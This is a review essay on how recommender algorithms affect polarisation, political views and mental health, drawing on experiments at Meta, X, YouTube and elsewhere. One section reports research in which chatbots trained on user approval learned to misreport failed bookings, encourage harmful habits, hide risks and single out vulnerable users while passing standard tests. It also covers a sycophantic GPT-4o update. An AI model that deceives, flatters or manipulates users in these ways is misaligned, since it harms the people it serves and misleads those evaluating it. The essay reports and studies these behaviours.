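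The most partisan people had more influence on the ranking, and the articles they pushed up then drew clicks from milder people on the same side. No part of the system had to predict or plan anything. But a hundredfold bonus for a like or share is extreme, and the experiment changed the bonus and the personalisation together, so it can't separate their effects. D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations suggest that personalisation did more to divide the two sides. The experiment also measured only clicks, and someone may click on a more extreme article because it is at the top, without becoming more extreme themselves.

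In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) measured the opinions of LLMs playing the users. Recommending new contacts, or posts from strangers, raised measures of polarisation and extremity by up to 0.12, with opinions on a scale from −1 to +1. The recommender in this study didn't learn either. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with human participants, because it is uncertain how closely LLMs' changes of mind resemble people's.

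### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot rewarded by a user's thumbs-up can receive that reward within a single conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small LLMs on the approval of simulated users. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the tests.

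The model's behaviour changed within a few rounds of training. It learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, or to talk them out of the trip. It also learned to encourage users who wanted support for a harmful habit. In another test, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who went ahead gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. That comes close to user tampering, because the model learned to influence what users did in a way that raised their later ratings.

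In the most worrying result, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while treating almost everyone else properly. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and flattery barely changed. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Using another LLM to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking test the model switched from lying to subtler discouragement.

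Training that looked only one or two steps ahead, as most of it did, was enough to produce these effects. Extending it to ten steps added little harm, apparently because the training became unstable. The results depend on simulated approval, since no real users took part.

Some evidence suggests that real users reward similar behaviour. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

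Training of this kind has also helped to make a released model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but trial users liked the update, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may explain only part of it. The model had learned to please users, but this does not show that it had learned to change them.

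In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with advice that people soon regret. But a longer horizon also brings back the incentive in Russell's argument, because people the chatbot has changed may be satisfied with the result.

### How far this applies to real feeds

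Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. None of the later studies described here examined whether a live feed had learned to change its users' opinions. Doing so would require records of what people saw, repeated measures of their opinions and access to the trained ranker, and outsiders rarely have all three.

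At least one large platform, the Chinese video app Kuaishou, has used reinforcement learning to train its recommender to keep users coming back over the long term. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) report that the system had been fully launched for a long time and had increased both retention and daily users.

Others have found it difficult to switch recommenders to reinforcement learning. *RecoMind* (2025), which presents a method for doing so, calls the switch costly and risky for existing systems. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) adds that feedback is sparse and that developers struggle to evaluate such systems before release. It also notes that recent recommenders built on language models mostly aim to predict the next interaction,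 even when they use reinforcement learning.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, optimizes for users' later behaviour without full reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that Pinterest's rankers still add up weighted predictions, much as X's does. Some of those predictions now cover what the user will do later in the session, with later actions counting for less. In one test, this raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%. Pinterest chose these stand-ins for long-term value partly because full reinforcement learning is hard to train and deploy. It also rewards posts that draw people into subjects outside their established interests, because it believes broader interests keep them coming back. This is a deliberate attempt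 to change users, but in the opposite direction from the narrowing Russell predicted.

Real opinions also seem to move much less than simulated ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule could raise a user's click rate from 40% to 75% within 30 posts, whereas the experiment on X found a small shift after several weeks, and only in one group of users. Effects that small are hard to learn from one person's clicks, but a platform might still learn from them, since Pinterest can detect a 0.1% change in weekly users by testing on a small share of its traffic. Whether a platform would profit from exploiting these effects depends largely on how long they last.

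## What feed experiments show about political beliefs and polarisation

The main feed experiments measure how a changed feed affects people's opinions while the change is in place, over periods from a single sitting to six months. Any effects are small, and whether they appear depends on what the researchers changed and which opinions they asked about. None of the experiments tracked opinions for long after feeds went back to normal, so they can't show how long an effect lasts.

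### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, Meta and outside academics ran three large experiments on users' feeds. Meta could not block publication, and the academics took no money from the company. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who observed the project independently, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta's control of the agenda had affected the researchers' independence.

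Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some volunteers. The Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023) puts the sample at about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. People saw more political content on both platforms and spent much less time there, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. But the chronological feed did not significantly change how far apart people stood on issues, how they felt about the other party or how much they knew about politics.

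Another experiment looked at echo chambers, feeds in which people hear mostly from those who agree with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how common such feeds are. The median American user got 50.4% of their posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Most of the posts people saw had little to do with politics, since political posts and news each made up roughly 7% of what the median user saw.

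The researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feed for half of 23,377 volunteers. Such posts fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%, or from 143 a day to 92. More of the posts that replaced them came from sources with no clear leaning than from sources on the other side. The volunteers also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests they had some interest in seeing them.

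Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded content in people's Facebook feeds and found no significant change in any of their eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. None of the 272 estimates for particular groups, such as conservatives or people with little political knowledge, was significant either. The researchers suggest several possible reasons: politics is a small part of Facebook, Facebook is a small part of what people read and hear, and opinions are hard to shift in the middle of a presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, they did not test an increase in like-minded content, which might have had a larger effect.

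The remaining experiment removed reshared posts, which can spread far beyond the original author's followers. Iyer reports that people then saw less political news and a larger share of posts from ideologically moderate sources (26.2%, up from 22.6%). Polarisation again didn't change. But people without reshares knew less about the news, by 0.07 SD, so resharing keeps some people informed even though it also spreads outrage.

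News coverage often summarised these results as "no effect". In a post on the three experiments, tecunningham (2023) objects that they could only rule out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 SD, measured after about six weeks on average. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by 1.1 SD over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 SD a year. An effect as large as a year of the national trend could therefore have been near the limit of what the experiments could detect.

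### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta also changed its algorithm while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 "break-glass" changes, temporary measures meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes in their paper. The changes matter because the algorithmic feed was the experiments' point of comparison, and Meta was altering it to show less news from untrustworthy sources.

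Bagchi and colleagues used separate Meta data to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. Untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. A good part of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have come from the emergency measures. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted every post from users whom Facebook had repeatedly flagged. The 24% fall was also measured over a period that only partly overlapped with the experiment.

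The criticism weakens the finding on polarisation less, because Bagchi and colleagues had no data on opinions. If Facebook's ordinary feed is more polarising than the emergency version, the experiment could have underestimated how much leaving it reduces polarisation. This is less of a concern because participants had already spent almost six weeks on their assigned feeds by election day. However, tecunningham notes that Facebook had sharply reduced partisan content even before the experiments.

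*Science*, which had published the chronological-feed study, responded to the criticism with an editorial saying the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much, Courthouse News reports. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

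*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that later adjustments made news less visible on Facebook, so the feed people use today differs from both the ordinary feed of 2020 and the emergency one.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments only took people off an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues also moved some X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. After seven weeks, these users were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those left on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Together with the shift on Ukraine, these answers produced the overall move of 0.12 SD to the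 right.

Moving people off the algorithm did not detectably change any of these outcomes. The difference on the overall index was 0.02 SD, well within chance. A small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect, since about 3,760 people took part in that part of the study, compared with about 1,200 in the part that found a shift. Neither move had a detectable effect on which party people supported.

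Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by looking at the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen on each feed. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The kinds of accounts posting changed more. News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7% on the chronological feed to 11.3% on the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

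The algorithm promoted activists on both sides, but people new to it mainly started following conservative ones. Of the people new to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed, so the researchers compared the chronological feeds of both groups, including those that people on the algorithm would have seen if they had switched tabs. After seven weeks on the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the other group's, an increase of 60%.

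Long-standing users of the algorithm had presumably begun following such accounts before the experiment. When the researchers switched it off, those users still followed the accounts, so they kept seeing much of what the algorithm had introduced them to. Consistent with this, chronological users who switched to the algorithm ended up with views on Zelensky, policy priorities and the Trump investigations close to those of people who had used it throughout. The similarity could be partly coincidence, because the groups differed in other ways from the start.

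Those differences are the main rival explanation for the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to reject the default feed and to react differently to it. Random assignment shows that the algorithm changed whom people followed, but not that the new follows changed their opinions, since the posts the algorithm displayed directly might also have done so.

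Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample is too small to be certain, but if the pattern is real, the feed mostly strengthened views among people already open to them.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between algorithmic and chronological feeds changes many things at once, so it can't show which kind of post affects people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only the ranking of posts expressing partisan animosity, and did so without help from X. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) stresses the importance of working independently, because platforms rarely agree to collaborate on such research.

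The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server. An LLM then checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that such posts made up about a tenth of participants' normal feeds.

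The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension changed nothing for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds for a week, which cut the number of these posts they saw by 91%. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

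People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny or about twice as large as the estimates. But the two results are more convincing together than either would be alone, because they come from separate experiments and each went in the expected direction. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between Democrats and Republicans.

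The second result is more striking because the treatment was smaller. The extension moved a median of 22 hostile posts a day down the feed in the first experiment but added a median of only five in the second. Adding hostile posts may have a stronger effect than removing them, although the estimates are too rough to establish this. Nyhan and colleagues suspected the same of like-minded content.

About three quarters of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They spent about as long on the site and liked and reposted about as often as before, as far as a study of this size could detect. The extension also briefly changed how angry and sad participants felt, but this change didn't appear in the survey afterwards.

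The experiment shows that a ranker could raise or lower hostility between parties, but not how much X's own ranker does so. In this sample, hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts got more than non-political ones. A ranker that rewards engagement may therefore promote hostile posts along with other political posts.

### Five alternative rankers over six months

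A week is too short to show whether people get used to a changed feed. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used similar extensions for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They randomly assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers:

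- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced some political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that an LLM predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
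- Add News inserted articles from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

Taken together, the five rankers reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feeling thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, because they felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. All five rankers had estimated effects in the same direction, but only two were individually significant: Add News (0.044 SD) and the ranker that both promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042 SD).

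Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with a national increase of about 0.6 degrees a year, which means the rankers undid roughly two and a half years of that increase. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than the SD figure does. An effect of 0.027 SD is about one year's share of the 1.1 SD rise over 40 years, though the two figures come from different indexes. The pooled result also only just passes the usual test of significance, and it was one of ten main outcomes. The rankers had no detectable effect on support for political violence or empathy for the other side. They also had no detectable effect on knowledge of the news, which is surprising for the ranker that added news.

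The altered feeds reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. The increase suggests that X's feed was not perfectly tuned to hold attention, since any outside change to such a feed should have reduced the time people spent there. The results also suggest that a platform could use a less divisive ranker without losing much of users' time. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which put unfamiliar accounts in their feeds.

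### YouTube's recommendations

YouTube became the standard example of a "rabbit hole", in which each recommended video is more extreme than the last. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a copy of YouTube they had built. Across four experiments, 8,883 Americans watched real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

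In the first three experiments, people started with a video from one side and then chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. For half of them, two recommendations agreed with the video they had just seen and two disagreed. For the others, three agreed and one disagreed. Liu and colleagues took the recommendations from YouTube and changed only the mix, so viewers had realistic choices.

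The slanted mix changed which videos people chose. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced recommendations, liberals chose a liberal video 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose one 12 points less often. Their opinions hardly changed. The two exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect on affective polarisation or trust in the media. The starting video mattered more than the recommendations. Moderates' opinions depended on which side's video they saw first, so the videos themselves could persuade people.

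In the fourth experiment, participants couldn't choose their videos. Some saw a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, while others saw videos that stayed at one level of extremity. This didn't substantially change attitudes either. When the researchers analysed transcripts, they found that YouTube's real recommendations on these topics tended to follow extreme videos with slightly more moderate ones rather than more extreme ones.

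People spent an average of 23 minutes on the copied site, which is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with years of watching YouTube. Liu and colleagues can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small number of vulnerable people. They also describe a longer study in which Haroon and others nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news. That study also changed what people watched, but found no detectable change in their attitudes.

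### Why the results differ

The findings on affective polarisation conflict less than their headlines suggest.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Length | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological instead of algorithmic | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | No significant change |
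| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts down or up | 1,256 | 10 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankers | 9,386 | 6 months | 0.027 SD lower |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted video recommendations | 8,883 | One sitting | No consistent change |

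Stray and colleagues found an effect smaller than the 0.03 SD that the Meta experiments could rule out. The chronological-feed study could easily have missed an effect that small, although the study of like-minded sources was somewhat more sensitive. The underlying effects may therefore be nearly the same size, even though the result was significant across Stray and colleagues' three platforms and not in the Meta experiments on Facebook.

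The results probably also depend on what the researchers changed. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all the posts most likely to cause hostility and nothing else. Facebook's chronological feed cut incivility but added political and untrustworthy content, and those changes may have worked against each other. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly by comparing the different changes on the same platform at the same time. Immediate reactions are also stronger than lasting ones. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the 2023 Twitter audit, found that posts chosen by the algorithm made readers feel 0.17 SD worse about the other side as they read them, but seven weeks of using the same platform's algorithmic feed produced no measurable change in affective polarisation.

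The X study is different because it found a change in opinions on issues. Views about a foreign war or a current investigation may be easier to shift than a party loyalty held for decades. Nyhan and colleagues measured whether people's positions became more consistent with their own side's. If a feed moved everyone to the right, conservatives would become more consistent and liberals less, so the average might not move. Nyhan and colleagues also checked whether the effects differed between liberals and conservatives, which should have revealed such a shift, and found no difference.

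Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Meta experiments found nothing because they only switched the algorithm off, after years in which it had influenced whom people followed. If long use locks in the effects, people who joined recently might respond more to a changed feed. Nyhan and colleagues saw no difference by how long people had been on Facebook, but this is a weak test because even the newer members may have been there long enough for the effects to lock in. A proper test would assign people to a feed on the day they open an account. The X study wasn't such a test because its participants already used X regularly, as Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

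### The platform and its owner

Elon Musk's preferences may not explain the rightward shift on X. The experiment took place a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before he bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggests that the algorithm promoted whatever drew engagement, which happened to be conservative content in that setting. In another country, or with a different mix of users, the same algorithm might favour left-wing content. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend partly on an owner's preferences. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because both would produce the same feed.

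Researchers can remove the owner's influence by building the ranker themselves. William Brady and his colleagues did this for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), using Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. According to Northwestern University (2026), they assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One imitated the engagement ranking of the big platforms, another was chronological, and the third diversified posts so that extreme ones were less dominant. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the engagement feed amplified moral, emotional and toxic posts and those that favoured the user's own group. The other two feeds showed people less contentious content, and people still enjoyed using them. Engagement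 ranking can therefore promote hostility even if the platform's owner has no political aim. Whether it also favours one party presumably depends on who posts and who responds.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* covered Facebook, Reddit and X. Each participant's extension changed the feeds on whichever of these platforms they used, and the surveys measured one set of opinions per person. The result is an average across the platforms, so it can't show which one contributed most.

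### One person's feed and everyone's

All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals. People on Facebook's chronological feed still saw posts from friends with algorithmic feeds, who might have found and shared those posts because of the algorithm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such interactions make randomised trials on individuals a poor way to study the polarisation of a society.

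Stray and colleagues expect their rankers would have a larger effect if a platform used them for everyone, because politicians and popular accounts would have less reason to post attacks, and users who became less polarised would share fewer polarising posts. Their experiment couldn't measure either of these changes. tecunningham roughly estimates that social media's total effect on polarisation, including longer exposure and the influence of friends, could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would detect. If so, the Meta results would be compatible with a large effect on the country as a whole.

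The same post gives good reasons to doubt that social media is the main cause of American polarisation. Polarisation began rising about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries adopted the same platforms without a similar rise. Cable television and talk radio also reach large partisan audiences in the United States. These points don't rule out a substantial contribution from social media in recent years, particularly since the data on who was online stop in 2012.

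### People and platforms that the experiments miss

Every experiment described here used American participants, and most took place around a presidential election. Even within the United States, the volunteers weren't typical. For the study of reshared posts, Meta showed its invitation to 14.6 million people, of whom 1.3% agreed to take part, and Iyer notes that the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. Nyhan and colleagues weighted their results to resemble Facebook's wider population, but weighting can't correct for whatever makes someone agree to join a study. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 qualified for the final sample, and the last survey received only 3,739 responses. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, so their results don't describe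 users who see almost no politics.

The extensions also work only in desktop browsers, although people do most of their scrolling on phones. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X only through its website during the study. Stray and colleagues could not change what participants saw in the mobile apps, so many probably spent much of their time on unaltered feeds. That would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of changing every feed a person sees. A platform can alter its own mobile feeds, as Meta did in 2020, but outside researchers then need its cooperation.

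The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these experiments covered TikTok. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created dummy accounts, trained them on either Democratic or Republican videos, and collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. The two groups of accounts received systematically different political content, and the differences weren't symmetrical between the parties. Because the accounts didn't belong to real users, the audit can't show how the videos affect the people who watch them.

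## What feeds and phones do to mood and mental health

Eight years before its election experiments on polarisation, Facebook tested whether a feed can change people's mood. For a week in January 2012, its software hid some friends' posts from 689,003 users without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the test. The researchers wanted to know whether written posts alone could cause emotional contagion, the spread of a feeling from one person to another.

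### Hiding happy and unhappy posts

The software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of emotional words. This made 46.8% of posts positive and 22.4% negative. One group of users lost some positive posts from their feeds, and another lost some negative ones. Depending on the user, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden when they opened the feed. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random, because having less to read might itself change what people write.

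Kramer and colleagues then measured the share of emotional words in the users' own posts. It changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Posts hidden | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest of these effects was 0.02 SD, enough to move someone from the median to about the 51st percentile. With some 155,000 people in each group, even an effect that small was very unlikely to be due to chance. Kramer and colleagues argued that tiny effects matter on a service this large, since even 0.001 SD would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. But that figure doesn't measure how many people became unhappy.

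Kramer and colleagues judged mood by the words in users' posts and didn't ask users how they felt. Those words are a poor measure of mood. A word counter scores "not happy" as positive because it contains "happy". People also adjust their tone to their surroundings, so someone whose feed is full of condolences may hold back a joke without feeling any sadder. The paper argued that imitation can't explain everything, because hiding negative posts also led people to write more positive words. But tact could explain that too, since a cheerful post seems more fitting when friends aren't grieving.

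Hiding positive posts also made people write about 3% fewer words, compared with 0.3% fewer for hiding negative posts. Anyone designing a ranker to encourage posting would thus have had a reason to keep positive posts in the feed.

The experiment became notorious mainly because of how Facebook obtained consent. According to the paper, users had given informed consent by agreeing to the company's Data Use Policy when they joined. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided that its rules on human research didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish the paper, noting that a private company had no duty to follow the US rules that the journal normally requires. But he was concerned that Facebook might not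 have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

### Anger and sadness while scrolling

In two experiments with hostile political posts on X, Piccardi and colleagues occasionally placed short surveys in participants' feeds, asking them to rate each emotion from 0 to 100. In one experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points lower than the control group did, and their sadness 3.7 points lower. In the other, people who saw more hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points higher and their sadness 4.4 points higher. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt.

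These surveys appeared close to where a hostile post was, or would have been, so they probably measured people's reactions near their strongest. When participants looked back on the whole week, the researchers found no significant difference in how often they remembered feeling each emotion. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. The later survey was also less precise, with five answers from "never" to "all the time", so it could have missed a small increase in brief moments of anger.

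*EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content*, a 2025 experiment, examined the emotional tone of short videos, not their politics. A week of videos slanted towards either positive or negative content changed people's behaviour and their brain activity while watching, and the two slants affected their emotions very differently. EEG recordings can show that people respond to videos differently, but not that their mental health has changed.

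### Going without Facebook or Instagram

Another part of the 2020 election project with Meta paid people to stay off the apps altogether. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. The treatment groups were offered $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The control groups were offered $25 to do so for only the first of those weeks, so the experiment measured the effect of five more weeks away.

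Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks. On an index of all three, leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations (SD) and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes in the project. Averaged across both apps and all three questions, the improvement was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect.

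Facebook's effect was larger among people aged 35 and over than among younger adults. Instagram's was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD. The estimates for the other Instagram groups were less than half that size and could have been zero. This fits the widespread concern about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the Instagram groups fell just short of significance. The experiment included nobody under 18.

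Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use for a subset of participants and found that those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes a day less, but their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes. At least for Instagram, the improvement in mood probably came mainly from differences between the apps rather than from extra time offline.

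The results may not apply to everyone. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment. The election was also a stressful time, and the control groups' emotional state worsened by about 0.07 to 0.09 SD as it approached. But people who were more involved in politics did not benefit significantly more from leaving, so this comparison doesn't suggest that political posts caused the effect.

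### Blocking the internet on a phone

A much smaller trial reduced phone use itself and found much larger effects. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 American and Canadian iPhone users to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half started immediately, while the other half served as a control group for two weeks before starting their own block.

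Screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Across both groups, mental health improved by 0.56 and well-being by 0.45. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.060 SD for leaving Facebook, because Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the SD of people's changes instead of the SD of their scores. Their published averages and standard errors imply that in the first two weeks, mental health improved by roughly 0.4 SD of scores relative to the control group, and well-being by a little under 0.3 SD. Both are still several times the effect of leaving Facebook.

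Expectations could account for some of the improvement. Participants knew the study was about phones and well-being, and 83% of them were already motivated to cut down. Castelo and colleagues say the effect on depression was larger than that of antidepressants, but drug trials usually compare the drug with a placebo, and there is no placebo for a phone block. Expectations are less likely to affect a computer test of attention. Participants had to press a key when they saw a picture of a city but not a mountain, and after two weeks they had improved by about as much as people typically decline over ten years of ageing. But someone who expects to concentrate better may try harder.

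The claim that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three main measures is less impressive than it sounds. During the first two weeks, when the control group blocked nothing, 47% of that group improved on well-being, 52% on mental health and 46% on attention. If those improvements were independent of one another, about 86% of the control group would also have improved on at least one measure.

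Only 266 of the 467 people set up the block, and only 119 kept it active for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main analysis included people who didn't keep it active that long, which makes the average improvement more striking. But it left out people who did not complete all the surveys, and they had worse mental health to begin with.

During the block, people spent more time meeting others, exercising and being outdoors, and slept slightly more. Castelo and colleagues estimate that these changes explain much of the improvement in mood. It's unclear how much of the benefit came from losing social media, because the block also removed email, news and everything else online.

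### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

If one person leaves a social network, their friends are still on it. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) instead studied what happened when whole colleges joined Facebook. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other US colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. The study combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of students' health, and compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it.

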